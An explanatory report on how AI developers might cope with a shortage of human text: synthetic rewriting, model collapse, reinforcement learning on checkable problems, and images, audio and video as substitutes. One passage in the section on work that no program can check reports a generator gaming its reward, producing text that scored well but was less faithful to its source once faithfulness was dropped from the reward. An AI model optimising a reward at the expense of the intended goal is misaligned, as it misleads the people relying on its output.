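A developer with spare chips can have a model write new text or rewrite existing text, then train a model on the result, which researchers call synthetic data. This mostly gets more use out of what people have already written. If synthetic data taught a model as much as human text does, the shortage would disappear, because the supply would depend only on computing power. Developers can also have a model practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and train it on the results of its attempts. Practice needs very little text but requires a reliable check.

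### How models write training text

The most common method is rewriting. Software gives a web page to a language model, called the generator, and asks it to restate the page in another form, such as a Wikipedia-style article or a set of questions and answers. For example, a sentence about the military origins of a forecasting method becomes a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. The generator supplies new wording for facts already on the page.

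In textbook-style generation, a model starts from a topic instead of an existing page and writes a chapter, tutorial or story from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, a public collection, has more than 39 million such documents.

Training on textbook-style text is a form of distillation, with the model that generates the text as teacher and the new model as student. A student can gain a lot from a stronger teacher, but *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the student's improvement soon levels off near the teacher's performance. Distillation is therefore a good way to make a cheaper model, but it does less for a developer whose model is already the best available.

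DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested how much of the benefit depends on the teacher's knowledge. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), it trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Average accuracy on 14 tests was about 47 percent with either Cosmopedia text or plain summaries of web pages, compared with 45.5 percent for models that read the same web pages twice. Most of Cosmopedia's advantage in this test could therefore come from packing information more densely.

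### Rewriting when web text is plentiful

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on web pages rewritten by a language model learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web pages. But in the larger training runs, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on synthetic textbook-style text gave a clearly higher loss.

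Their ordinary pages were unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from the generator cleaning up bad pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic text with DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection, by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. DCLM alone averaged 13.77 on 12 tests. The table shows the scores for pages that a generator had rewritten in four formats.

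| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

All four mixtures beat DCLM, but three of the four formats scored below it when used alone. In a later comparison with a better generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from text that resembles the tests.

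The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and found that the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent. Niklaus and colleagues measured test scores and found the best results at 60 to 80 percent.

Generators did not need to be large. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters worked better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better. Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion parameters were enough for most of their instructions. They also found that variety mattered more than neatness. When they prompted Qwen 3 to write maths problems, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Another generator, SmolLM2, often left its solutions unfinished, but its text was more varied and the models trained on it performed better.

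Small generators make synthetic text cheap. Writing a token takes about 2n operations for a generator with n parameters, and training on that token takes 6N for a model with N parameters, so writing adds a fraction of

2n/6N = n/3N

to the cost of training. With a generator of 1.7 billion parameters and a model with 49 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about 1.2 percent, or roughly twice as much once the generator has also read the source page. In practice the share of chip time is higher, because chips do fewer useful operations per second when generating text than when training. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). At that rate, 33 trillion tokens would take about a million GPU-hours.

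It is less clear whether rewriting helps the largest models as much. Kang and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that its advantage shrinks as models grow. DatologyAI found a gain of about 7 percentage points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but it rewrote carefully selected pages and compared the result with a lightly filtered collection.

### Rewriting when human text is short

Most of these comparisons measured how quickly a model learns when more web text is available. For a developer facing a shortage, synthetic text has to work better than training on the same human text again.

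Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave each of their models a tenth of the text that the 20-to-1 rule prescribes. A small generator rewrote the text, and whenever the model stopped improving, they retrained the generator to favour material the model had not yet absorbed. These are the average scores on nine tests for a model with 2 billion parameters:

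| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4 billion human tokens, repeated | 54.5% |
| The same 4 billion tokens, plus rewritten versions | 58.6% |
| 70 billion different human tokens | 57.8% |

By this measure, 4 billion human tokens and their rewritten versions were equivalent to 74 billion fresh tokens, while repeating the human tokens alone was equivalent to 22 billion. The gain over repetition was 3.4-fold here and 5.2-fold for a model with 400 million parameters.

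In a stricter comparison, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. The researchers trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of human text and measured loss on ordinary web text. Their baseline already made the most of scarce text by using strong weight decay and tuning how often the text was repeated. Rewriting every document 32 times lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. The gains had almost stopped by 32 rewrites.

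Joining related pieces into very long documents worked better. Placing all the rewritten versions of a page one after another, followed by the original, raised the saving to 1.64-fold. The best method split each page into sections and had the generator write reasoning that led from one section to the next. This raised the saving to 1.80-fold, with less sign of levelling off.

Yu and Xiong's tests probably overstate the value of synthetic text, because most are multiple-choice questions and the team guided its generator partly with a collection of worked language tasks. On HellaSwag, the model with 2 billion parameters still scored lower (53.9 percent) than the model trained on fresh text (56.5 percent). The saving for general use is therefore more likely to be near twofold than fivefold. At the historical growth rate of training sets, a 1.48-fold saving delays a shortage by only about five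 months.

Even these savings may come partly from outside text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues used a generator from the Llama 3.1 family, which Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many as their student models received. Yu and Xiong also started from an existing model. DatologyAI's experiment had the same problem. It used a generator to continue half-finished paragraphs, and 10 billion human tokens plus 10 billion tokens of continuations gave the same accuracy as 20 billion human tokens, 46.2 percent, but the generator could have added facts from its own training data. A developer that has already used all the good public text cannot turn to a generator trained on more of it.

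Yang and colleagues removed this advantage by training the generator only on the text available to the student. They found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method. They trained a model to write the second document when given the first, then applied it to the whole collection. The results often developed an idea from the original in a new way instead of just paraphrasing it. They tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens of human text and training on a total of 1 trillion tokens. It worked better than training on the human text 20 times. Yang and colleagues report that it achieved "a significant fraction" of the improvement possible with 20 times as much distinct text.

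Kim, Kotha and colleagues offer another reason to think the gains come from more than knowledge transferred from the generator. Synthetic text helped more when they made the student model five times larger and kept the same generator. If the gains came only from that transfer, a more capable student should have benefited less.

### Model collapse

If each generation of models learns from the output of the last, errors can build up. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called the result of repeating this cycle many times model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that the researchers distinguished an early stage, in which rare material disappears, from a late stage, in which the output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

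*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error. A finite sample leaves out some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent everything in the sample, and training may not find the best version of the model.

A bell curve is enough to show the effect of finite samples. Suppose that a model consists only of an average and a variance (a measure of spread), and that each generation estimates them from 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. The usual estimate of the variance is slightly too low on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/100. After k generations, the expected variance as a share of the original is

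(1 − 1/100)^k

That leaves 37 percent after 100 generations and almost nothing after 1,000. Now suppose that each generation keeps all the earlier numbers and adds 100 new ones. The variance then shrinks in generation k by a factor of only

1 − 1/(100k²)

These losses get smaller so quickly that they add up to less than 2 percent, however long the process continues.

Much of the later debate concerns this difference between replacing human data and adding to it. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that when data accumulate, errors probably stay bounded even as the human share falls towards zero, though in some cases only if the production of synthetic data does not speed up too much. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulation protects well-behaved models, but proves that others can collapse even when data accumulate.

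Developers are unlikely to replace all their human text with synthetic text, since they have no reason to throw away what they hold. A more worrying theoretical result, known as strong model collapse, is that even a small share of synthetic text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Context Collapse* puts that share as low as 0.1 percent. This would matter even to developers who make no synthetic text, because they collect machine-written pages from the web.

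Kang and colleagues found no such effect from rewritten pages. When they extrapolated to unlimited text and model size, every mixture of synthetic and web text gave a lower loss than web text alone. They point out that the theory relies on much simpler models. Their textbook-style text did raise the loss in ways the theory predicts, especially in small training sets, so the danger seems to depend on how closely the generated text follows human sources. They tested only one round of generation, so their results would not show damage that builds up over many rounds.

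Keeping a model's rewrites faithful to the source takes some effort. When Yu and Xiong used their generator to turn web pages into questions and answers, only 35 percent of its output was faithful to the page. After they trained it to stay faithful, 96 percent was. Its rewritten text also became more varied, though still somewhat less varied than human text.

### Can a model's output contain anything new?

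Even when generated text is perfectly faithful to its sources, it is limited by what they contain. If no document in the training set records how a village council voted last week, a model can only guess the result, however many times it rewrites those documents.

Information theory makes this precise with the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for facts about the world, D for the human text, and S for synthetic text that a model produces from D alone. I(W; D) is the amount of information that D gives about W. Then

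I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

Someone who already has D also learns nothing more about W from S. The inequality holds for any generator, however capable.

The formal definition of information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The product of two large prime numbers fully determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Writing the primes next to the product adds no information in the formal sense, but it saves every real reader that work. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity even when it adds no information in the formal sense.

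Their clearest example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2018. It started with the rules of each game and no records of human play, and became better than any person by playing against itself. The rules fit on about a page, yet in principle they determine the best move in every position. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can find, and that this structure may not be useful for a particular task.

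Language models can also gain from their own output. In their earlier work, Kim and colleagues distilled one model into another of the same size, and the student had a lower loss than its teacher. But the gain has a limit. In the later study, an ensemble of these self-distilled models levelled off at an estimated loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for an ensemble of ordinary models. Rewriting with the Llama generator lowered that limit by at least 0.12. Some of this improvement may come from clearer presentation and some from Llama's broader training data, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

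New information can enter when something outside the text tests the model's output. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. A check that picks out the successful attempt supplies

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

of information about which attempt to trust. If the check is a laboratory measurement or a customer's complaint, it can bring in facts that no document contained. Checking a mathematical proof is itself a computation, so it adds nothing that an unlimited reader could not have worked out. For a real model, both kinds of check can be valuable.

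### Practice with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. It suits problems that a program can mark, such as sums with known answers, proofs in a formal language, code with tests, and games with rules. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training step on mathematics problems:

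1. Software picks 48 problems from a collection of about 53,000.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at each. An attempt can include up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 tokens of solution.
3. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward.
4. For each problem, the software subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts from the reward of each one. The result is called the advantage.
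5. The software adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much any one attempt can change the model.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives each correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The training problems therefore need to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

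The model writes almost all the text in this process. In one step, it can produce 11 million tokens of attempts from 48 short problems. If each problem were 200 tokens long, the whole collection of problems would also come to about 11 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text that Llama 3.1 trained on. Developers can also reuse the problems many times, because the model writes new attempts on every pass.

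### How the gains grow with compute

Gains from practice follow an S-shaped curve. Khatri and colleagues fit the share of correct attempts, R, as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share correct at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches with unlimited compute. C is the compute used for practice, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 91 percent of its possible gain using ten times C_mid, and 99 percent using a hundred times C_mid.

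In the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. But the curve applies to one model and one set of problems, so here too, adding compute alone eventually stops improving results.

Developers can raise that ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues also found that larger models had a higher ceiling. Several popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a model reached its ceiling.

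### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Practice may teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it may only make rare successes more frequent. To tell these apart, researchers compare models when each gets many tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If practice halves the chance per attempt, the 64 percent falls to 40 percent. Raising the chance per attempt from 50 to 90 percent on another problem makes almost no difference over 1,024 attempts, because success was already almost certain. Practice can therefore make a model much better on the first try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries.

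Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) often saw this pattern in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, especially in mathematics. They trained Qwen and Gemma models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training consistently raised accuracy on mathematics, and adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's coding. In many mathematics tests, though, the original model solved more problems within 1,024 attempts than the trained model did.

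The opposite happened on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original models rarely solved. After mathematics practice, Qwen's first-try success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and the share of puzzles it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, the training problems and the test. Other researchers have reported that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

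The team also classified the methods that Qwen used on 240 questions. The average number of different methods in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after practice. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence of new methods, because a method the original model used 5 percent of the time would be absent from 16 attempts 44 percent of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, coverage can narrow or widen without new strategies, through changes in how often the language model chooses each existing one.

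None of this establishes a limit on what practice can do. Their runs lasted 200 steps, compared with 7,400 in the largest run by Khatri and colleagues. A proof can also be new even if every method in it is old, and a model that reliably does what it used to manage once in a million tries may be more useful to a user than one that finds an unfamiliar method.

### Longer reasoning at answer time

Models can also use more compute without more human-written text by writing out their reasoning before they answer. The compute needed rises with the number of tokens, so 12,288 tokens of reasoning take about 40 times as much as a 300-token reply. Khatri and colleagues also trained models to use up to 32,768 tokens, and their scaling curve still gave good forecasts.

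A developer can instead sample many separate attempts and keep one that passes a check. The original Qwen model solved 3.8 percent of the BoxNet puzzles in one try and 34 percent in 1,024 tries, with no extra training. Two thirds remained unsolved because the model's successes were concentrated in a minority of the puzzles. If every puzzle had a 3.8 percent chance of success on each try, 1,024 tries would solve practically all of them.

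Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can also supply training data. A model uses a lot of compute to find a correct answer, and the developer then trains it to find such answers more directly. Reinforcement learning does this at every step. If answers can be checked reliably, the method can continue as the model improves, because problems that were too hard at first become suitable for practice.

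### What practice still takes from human text

A model can learn from practice only if it already succeeds occasionally. The tokenizer in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that picked tokens at random would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^51 attempts. Sixteen attempts per problem would almost certainly not find it. Pretraining on human text gives the model the language, the facts and a rough idea of how people solve such problems.

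AlphaZero could learn without human examples because every game ends in a result, even when both players choose legal moves at random. Playing against itself also meant it always had an opponent of suitable strength. A model that writes proofs or programs cannot easily start from random output, because almost every random string of tokens is nonsense.

The tasks often come from people too, as with the 53,000 mathematics problems, which someone wrote and recorded answers for. People do not always need to write the tasks, because a program can generate unlimited arithmetic questions or game positions, and formal proof checkers can check proofs of statements that a model proposes. It is harder to generate tasks that teach a model skills it can use elsewhere.

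### Work that no program can check

No program can reliably mark a legal opinion, a history essay or a piece of advice. Training on checkable problems might help with such work if what the models learn carries over, but Cheng and colleagues found this unpredictable. On many tests outside mathematics, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems.

Another approach is to use a second model as a judge. Yu and Xiong did this when they trained their generator, because no simple program can tell whether a rewritten page is faithful to the original. The judge agreed with the correct label 95 percent of the time. In a separate test, 76 percent of the trained generator's outputs kept more than 80 percent of the names in the source, up from 62 percent before training. A model's judgement can therefore replace an automatic check when the question is narrow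 and the judge can compare the answer with a source.

The same experiment also shows the risk. When Yu and Xiong left faithfulness out of the reward, the generator learned to produce text that scored well on the remaining measures but was less faithful to its source. The similarity between the rewritten text and the source fell to 0.52, from 0.68 before any training. For a legal opinion or an essay, there may be no source to compare with, and the judge may miss the same errors as the model it is marking.

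*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) says that firms can replace some data by using compute to generate text, but cannot replace the varied real-world data that covers unusual cases and new fields. Developers still need people to provide the examples and judgements in that data, and AI laboratories continue to pay experts to produce it.

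## Can images, audio and video take the place of text?

People take about two trillion photographs a year and upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Leading chatbots already accept pictures and sound, so a developer who has used up the good text could train on images, audio and video instead. That would ease the shortage only if there is enough of this material and if training on it also makes a model better at working with language.

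### How a picture becomes tokens

Before a language model can process a picture, software has to cut it into a grid of small squares and turn them into tokens. One method converts each square into a list of numbers, which the model processes as it would a word. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Another method replaces each square with the closest match from a fixed set of patterns, so that the picture becomes a string of code numbers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turned each picture into 1,024 codes from a set of 8,192, and represented each fiftieth of a second of speech with one of 2,000 codes.

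Video is a series of pictures, or frames, usually with sound. Models rarely process every frame. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to PPC Land's *google cuts gemini video analysis tokens*. Google's *Media resolution* gives the default rates for Gemini 3 and 4 as 70 tokens per frame and 25 per second of sound, or 95 tokens per second in total. Earlier models used 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second of sound. With some extra labelling, that came to about 300 tokens per second, as Anand noted in *How does Gemini process videos?*

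The same film therefore has three times as many tokens under the old settings as under the new ones. A count of video tokens mostly reflects the designer's settings. Text tokenizers differ much less, so a count of text tokens is a fair measure of how much text there is.

### The stock of images and video

*Will we run out of data?* estimates that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues first estimated how many text tokens hold as much information as one picture. One earlier study suggested at least three, while image software often uses hundreds. The researchers took the geometric mean, about 30, and applied it to each image and each second of video.

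The image figure corresponds to 10 trillion pictures, or ten years at a trillion a year. It includes all pictures taken, many of which never leave their owner's phone, so the public stock is smaller.

For video, the team started from YouTube's upload rate and assumed it had held for ten years. YouTube gets 7 percent of internet traffic, so they assumed it also holds 7 percent of all video:

500 hours per minute × 10 years ≈ 2.6 billion hours on YouTube

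2.6 billion ÷ 0.07 ≈ 37.5 billion hours in total

At 30 tokens per second, 37.5 billion hours of recordings comes to 4,050 trillion tokens. The published figure is a third of that, 1,350 trillion, which fits a rate of 10 tokens per second. The next table shows totals for the same recordings at several rates.

| Tokens per second | YouTube alone | All video |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (fits the published total) | 95 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
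| 30 (the stated assumption) | 280 trillion | 4,050 trillion |
| 95 (Gemini 3 and 4, default) | 900 trillion | 13,000 trillion |
| 300 (earlier Gemini models) | 2,800 trillion | 41,000 trillion |

The step from YouTube to all video is doubtful too. It multiplies the total by 14, but Villalobos and colleagues themselves find it hard to argue that other platforms hold more varied and useful video than YouTube. If those platforms together hold about as much as YouTube, the total only doubles.

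Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video are not plentiful enough to prevent a bottleneck. Adding the published figures for images and video to the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web makes the raw stock 4.2 times as large. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, the larger stock would last about 20 months longer. Counting the video's tokens at Gemini's default rate would appear to add another two years, although the amount of video would be the same.

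Unlike text, video is easy to produce in bulk, which is one reason Epoch AI expects text to run short first. If the 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 all recorded for a year, they would produce over a thousand times the existing stock of video. Most of that footage would show very little happening, so useful video is much harder to produce in bulk than video in general.

### Speech as a source of text

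Unlike the rest of a recording, speech can be transcribed into ordinary human language. A developer can add the transcripts to a text collection without having to show that pictures teach a model anything about words. Lectures, interviews and conversations may also contain information that nobody has written down.

The amount is limited by how fast people talk, which is 100 to 160 words a minute. At 150 words a minute and 0.8 words per token, an hour of uninterrupted speech gives

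150 × 60 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 11,250 tokens

Matching the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 would take 1.4 billion hours of such speech, more than half the YouTube estimate.

The table below gives an upper limit for each of three estimates of how much video exists, assuming that someone is talking during every second. The middle estimate is the published 1,350 trillion tokens divided by the stated 30 per second. The last column shows an illustrative correction, which assumes that a third of the running time contains speech and that half of this speech is distinct. Both fractions are guesses, because Villalobos and colleagues make no allowance for silence, music or copies.

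| Hours of video | Speech in every second | One third speech, half of it distinct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion (YouTube alone) | 30 trillion tokens | 5 trillion |
| 12.5 billion | 140 trillion | 23 trillion |
| 37.5 billion | 420 trillion | 70 trillion |

The filtered web holds about 100 trillion distinct tokens. If all the corrected speech were good enough to use, it would delay a shortage by three weeks to seven months. The speech would be a useful addition, and a large one for a developer with only 30 trillion tokens. But filtering would remove some of it, as it does with web pages, and transcription software makes mistakes.

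Transcribing speech also saves computing power. Gemini uses 25 tokens for each second of audio, about eight times as many as a transcript of the same words. The extra tokens carry tone of voice, accent and background noise, which matter for a voice assistant but add little to a model's knowledge of the subject being discussed.

### Competition and synergy

Speech alone will not make up for a large shortage of text, so replacing text depends mostly on what models can learn from images and video frames. These help a developer who is short of text only if training on them lowers the model's loss on text or improves its answers to written questions, an effect researchers call transfer.

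Aghajanyan and colleagues gave the subject its first general scaling law. They ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code. When a model trains on equal amounts of two kinds, they write its loss as

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − K + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind of data. K is the most that learning from both kinds together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by making one model learn both, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. If they add up to more than K, the two kinds of data compete, and separate models would do better. If they add up to less, there is synergy.

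For speech and text, the law predicted that reaching synergy with the least compute would take a model with 28 billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models of the same size.

That result suggested that developers could reach synergy by scaling up. However, the law predicts the average loss over speech and text, which can fall because the model got better at speech while its loss on text stayed the same. A developer short of text needs to know the effect on text alone.

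### What happens to text loss

Three studies from 2026 measured text separately. All three trained models from scratch on a mixture of data, so the effect of pictures would not be confused with what an existing language model had already learned.

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 sparse models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio. They express the effect of images as a change in the effective amount of text:

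effective text = D × e^(v × h)

Here h is the share of image tokens in the mixture, and v measures transfer from images to text. The team found that v was −0.558, and a negative value means that images reduce the effective amount of text. With one image token for every ten text tokens, h is 1/11 and the effective text is 95 percent of D, so adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels out about 50 billion of the text tokens. The images also take up room in the model, which handles text as if it had 4 percent fewer parameters. For audio, v was slightly positive, but it varied so much when the team left out one model size at a time that they treat the effect as zero.

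Wu and colleagues, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained every model on the same 250 billion tokens of text, plus as many as 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. The largest model had 3 billion active parameters. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Their models had 1.5 billion active parameters, and some trained on raw video with no captions.

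| Study | Added to the text | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Images with captions, 1 token per 10 of text | Like losing 5% of the text |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio | No reliable effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Images with text, 3 tokens per 10 of text | Average of 16 tests about the same |
| Tong and colleagues | Raw video, 1 token per token of text | Slightly lower loss on web text, slightly higher on a different collection |
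| Tong and colleagues | Images with captions, 1 token per token of text | Higher loss on both |

Captions may explain part of the disagreement. Tong and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the captions rather than the pictures, because captions are unlike ordinary prose and pull the model away from it. Captions written by a model differed more from web text than captions collected from the web did, and they did more harm. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained on captioned images, so the penalty they found may not apply to video without captions.

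The effect of training on images also varied with the design of the model. In Tong and colleagues' scaling experiments at 10^21 operations, ordinary models that also learned from images had a loss of 2.59 on web text, compared with 2.61 for text-only models. Among sparse models, those that learned from images had the higher loss, at 2.51 compared with 2.48. One would expect such small differences, in opposite directions, if images had almost no effect on how well the models handled text.

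Wu and colleagues' results hint that image data can replace a small amount of text. Their models with the most image data needed 16.9 percent more compute in total than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. But much of that compute went to the image data, and the models used 10 percent less compute on text. By their scaling rule, that corresponds to about 4 percent less text. So 75 billion tokens of images and captions would replace roughly 9 billion tokens of plain text.

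Even that small saving may not come from the pictures, because the image data included web documents and captions that people had written. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) shows how easily gains from text can be mistaken for gains from pictures. It tested models that, like Wu and colleagues', have no separately trained component for interpreting images, and measured how much their loss rose when each picture was replaced with a blank one. On pictures of text, the models' loss fell by 0.83 between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but blanking out the picture never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from getting better at language. On charts the models did use the picture, and their loss was 30 to 46 percent lower than with a blank one.

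*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) raises a similar problem with several earlier studies. They changed the share of pictures with matching text and the total amount of data at the same time, so their results don't show the effect of each change separately.

Most of these experiments also gave the models plenty of text, so they are better at detecting whether images harm text performance than at showing whether images can replace missing text. In a smaller experiment that comes closest to testing replacement, Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text with the same amounts of visual data. Adding visual data made very little difference to text performance. By comparison, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that going from 25 billion to 100 billion tokens of text would lower the loss by about 0.13. On this evidence, models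 can be trained on visual data as well as text without much harm to text performance, but visual data is not a substitute for more text.

Transfer from text to visual tasks was much stronger, so text can make up for a shortage of visual data more readily than visual data can for a shortage of text. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently made the models better at generating images. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of plain text also answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

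### Teaching an existing model with raw video

A developer would probably start with an existing language model. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 7 million YouTube clips without captions. At each step, the model predicted the numbers that represent the next piece of the picture. The clips came to 64.4 billion tokens, or about 155,000 hours of video sampled at one frame every five seconds.

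The team then taught both this model and a copy that had not trained on the video to follow instructions about images. The video-trained model scored 2.9 points higher on video tests and 5.1 points higher on image tests. Its average score on 14 text tests was also slightly higher, at 48.9 compared with 48.0.

The gain on text looks less impressive next to the original model, because learning to follow instructions about images made both versions worse at reasoning and the video only reduced the loss. The table shows how many points each version lost relative to the original.

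| Test | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −23.5 | −18.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | −17.7 | −16.5 |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | −15.0 | −9.5 |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the video had already adapted the model to visual tokens, so the later training needed to change it less. That would make video useful preparation for learning about images, but it is not evidence that the model learned to reason from video.

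Nearly all the improvement on images and video also came early, in the first 30 percent of training, or about 19 billion tokens. Scores changed by less than half a point after that. Hwang and colleagues cite the estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens as a reason to train on video, but their small model had stopped improving after about 1/70,000 of that amount. A larger model or a harder prediction task might keep learning longer.

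### Reasoning about space

The best evidence that training on images can improve reasoning in words comes from tests of spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues asked their models questions about mazes and maps described only in writing. Models that had trained on images did better than text-only models. The difference was small for models with 71 million and 128 million parameters and grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

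The models that saw images trained on 325 billion tokens in total, while the others trained on 250 billion, so the gain on mazes and maps may have come from the extra training rather than the images. A third group trained on 75 billion extra tokens of text would have tested this. Still, the average over all 16 text tests barely changed, so more training alone does not obviously explain the gain.

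Tong and colleagues tested physical planning more directly. They gave a model four views from a moving robot and a movement written as text, and had it predict the next view. To plan a route, software used the model to predict the results of 120 possible sequences of movements and looked for the one whose final view was closest to a picture of the goal.

A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of ordinary video planned better routes than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, the model performed about as well as it could once navigation data made up just 1 percent of the mixture. It had evidently learned much of what it needed about movement from unrelated video. This is a strong reason for a company building robots to train on video, but the value of video to a company selling help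 with contracts or tax returns is much less clear.

### What video costs in compute

At its default rates, Gemini would sample 5,400 frames from a 90-minute lecture and convert the frames and sound into about 513,000 tokens. A transcript of the lecture has about 17,000. Training a model on the recording would therefore take about 30 times as much compute as training it on the transcript. The recording would add the diagrams on the slides, but thousands of its frames would be nearly identical views of the lecturer.

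A newer Gemini mode cuts the number of tokens used for video by up to 88 percent, according to PPC Land. It selects which parts of a video to process and whether to use the pictures, the sound or the transcript. The saving applies to answering questions about a video, where the question guides the selection, and not to training, where nobody knows in advance which frames will be useful.

Training on the full 37.5 billion hours of video at 95 tokens per second would take about 390 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set, and so about 390 times the compute for a model of the same size. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would take 3.7 years. The amount of compute doesn't rule this out for a developer with more chips than text, since the purpose is to use spare chips. But the developer could instead use those chips, for example, to train a larger model, make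 several passes over the text or train on problems with checkable answers, all of which have shown clearer benefits for language tasks.

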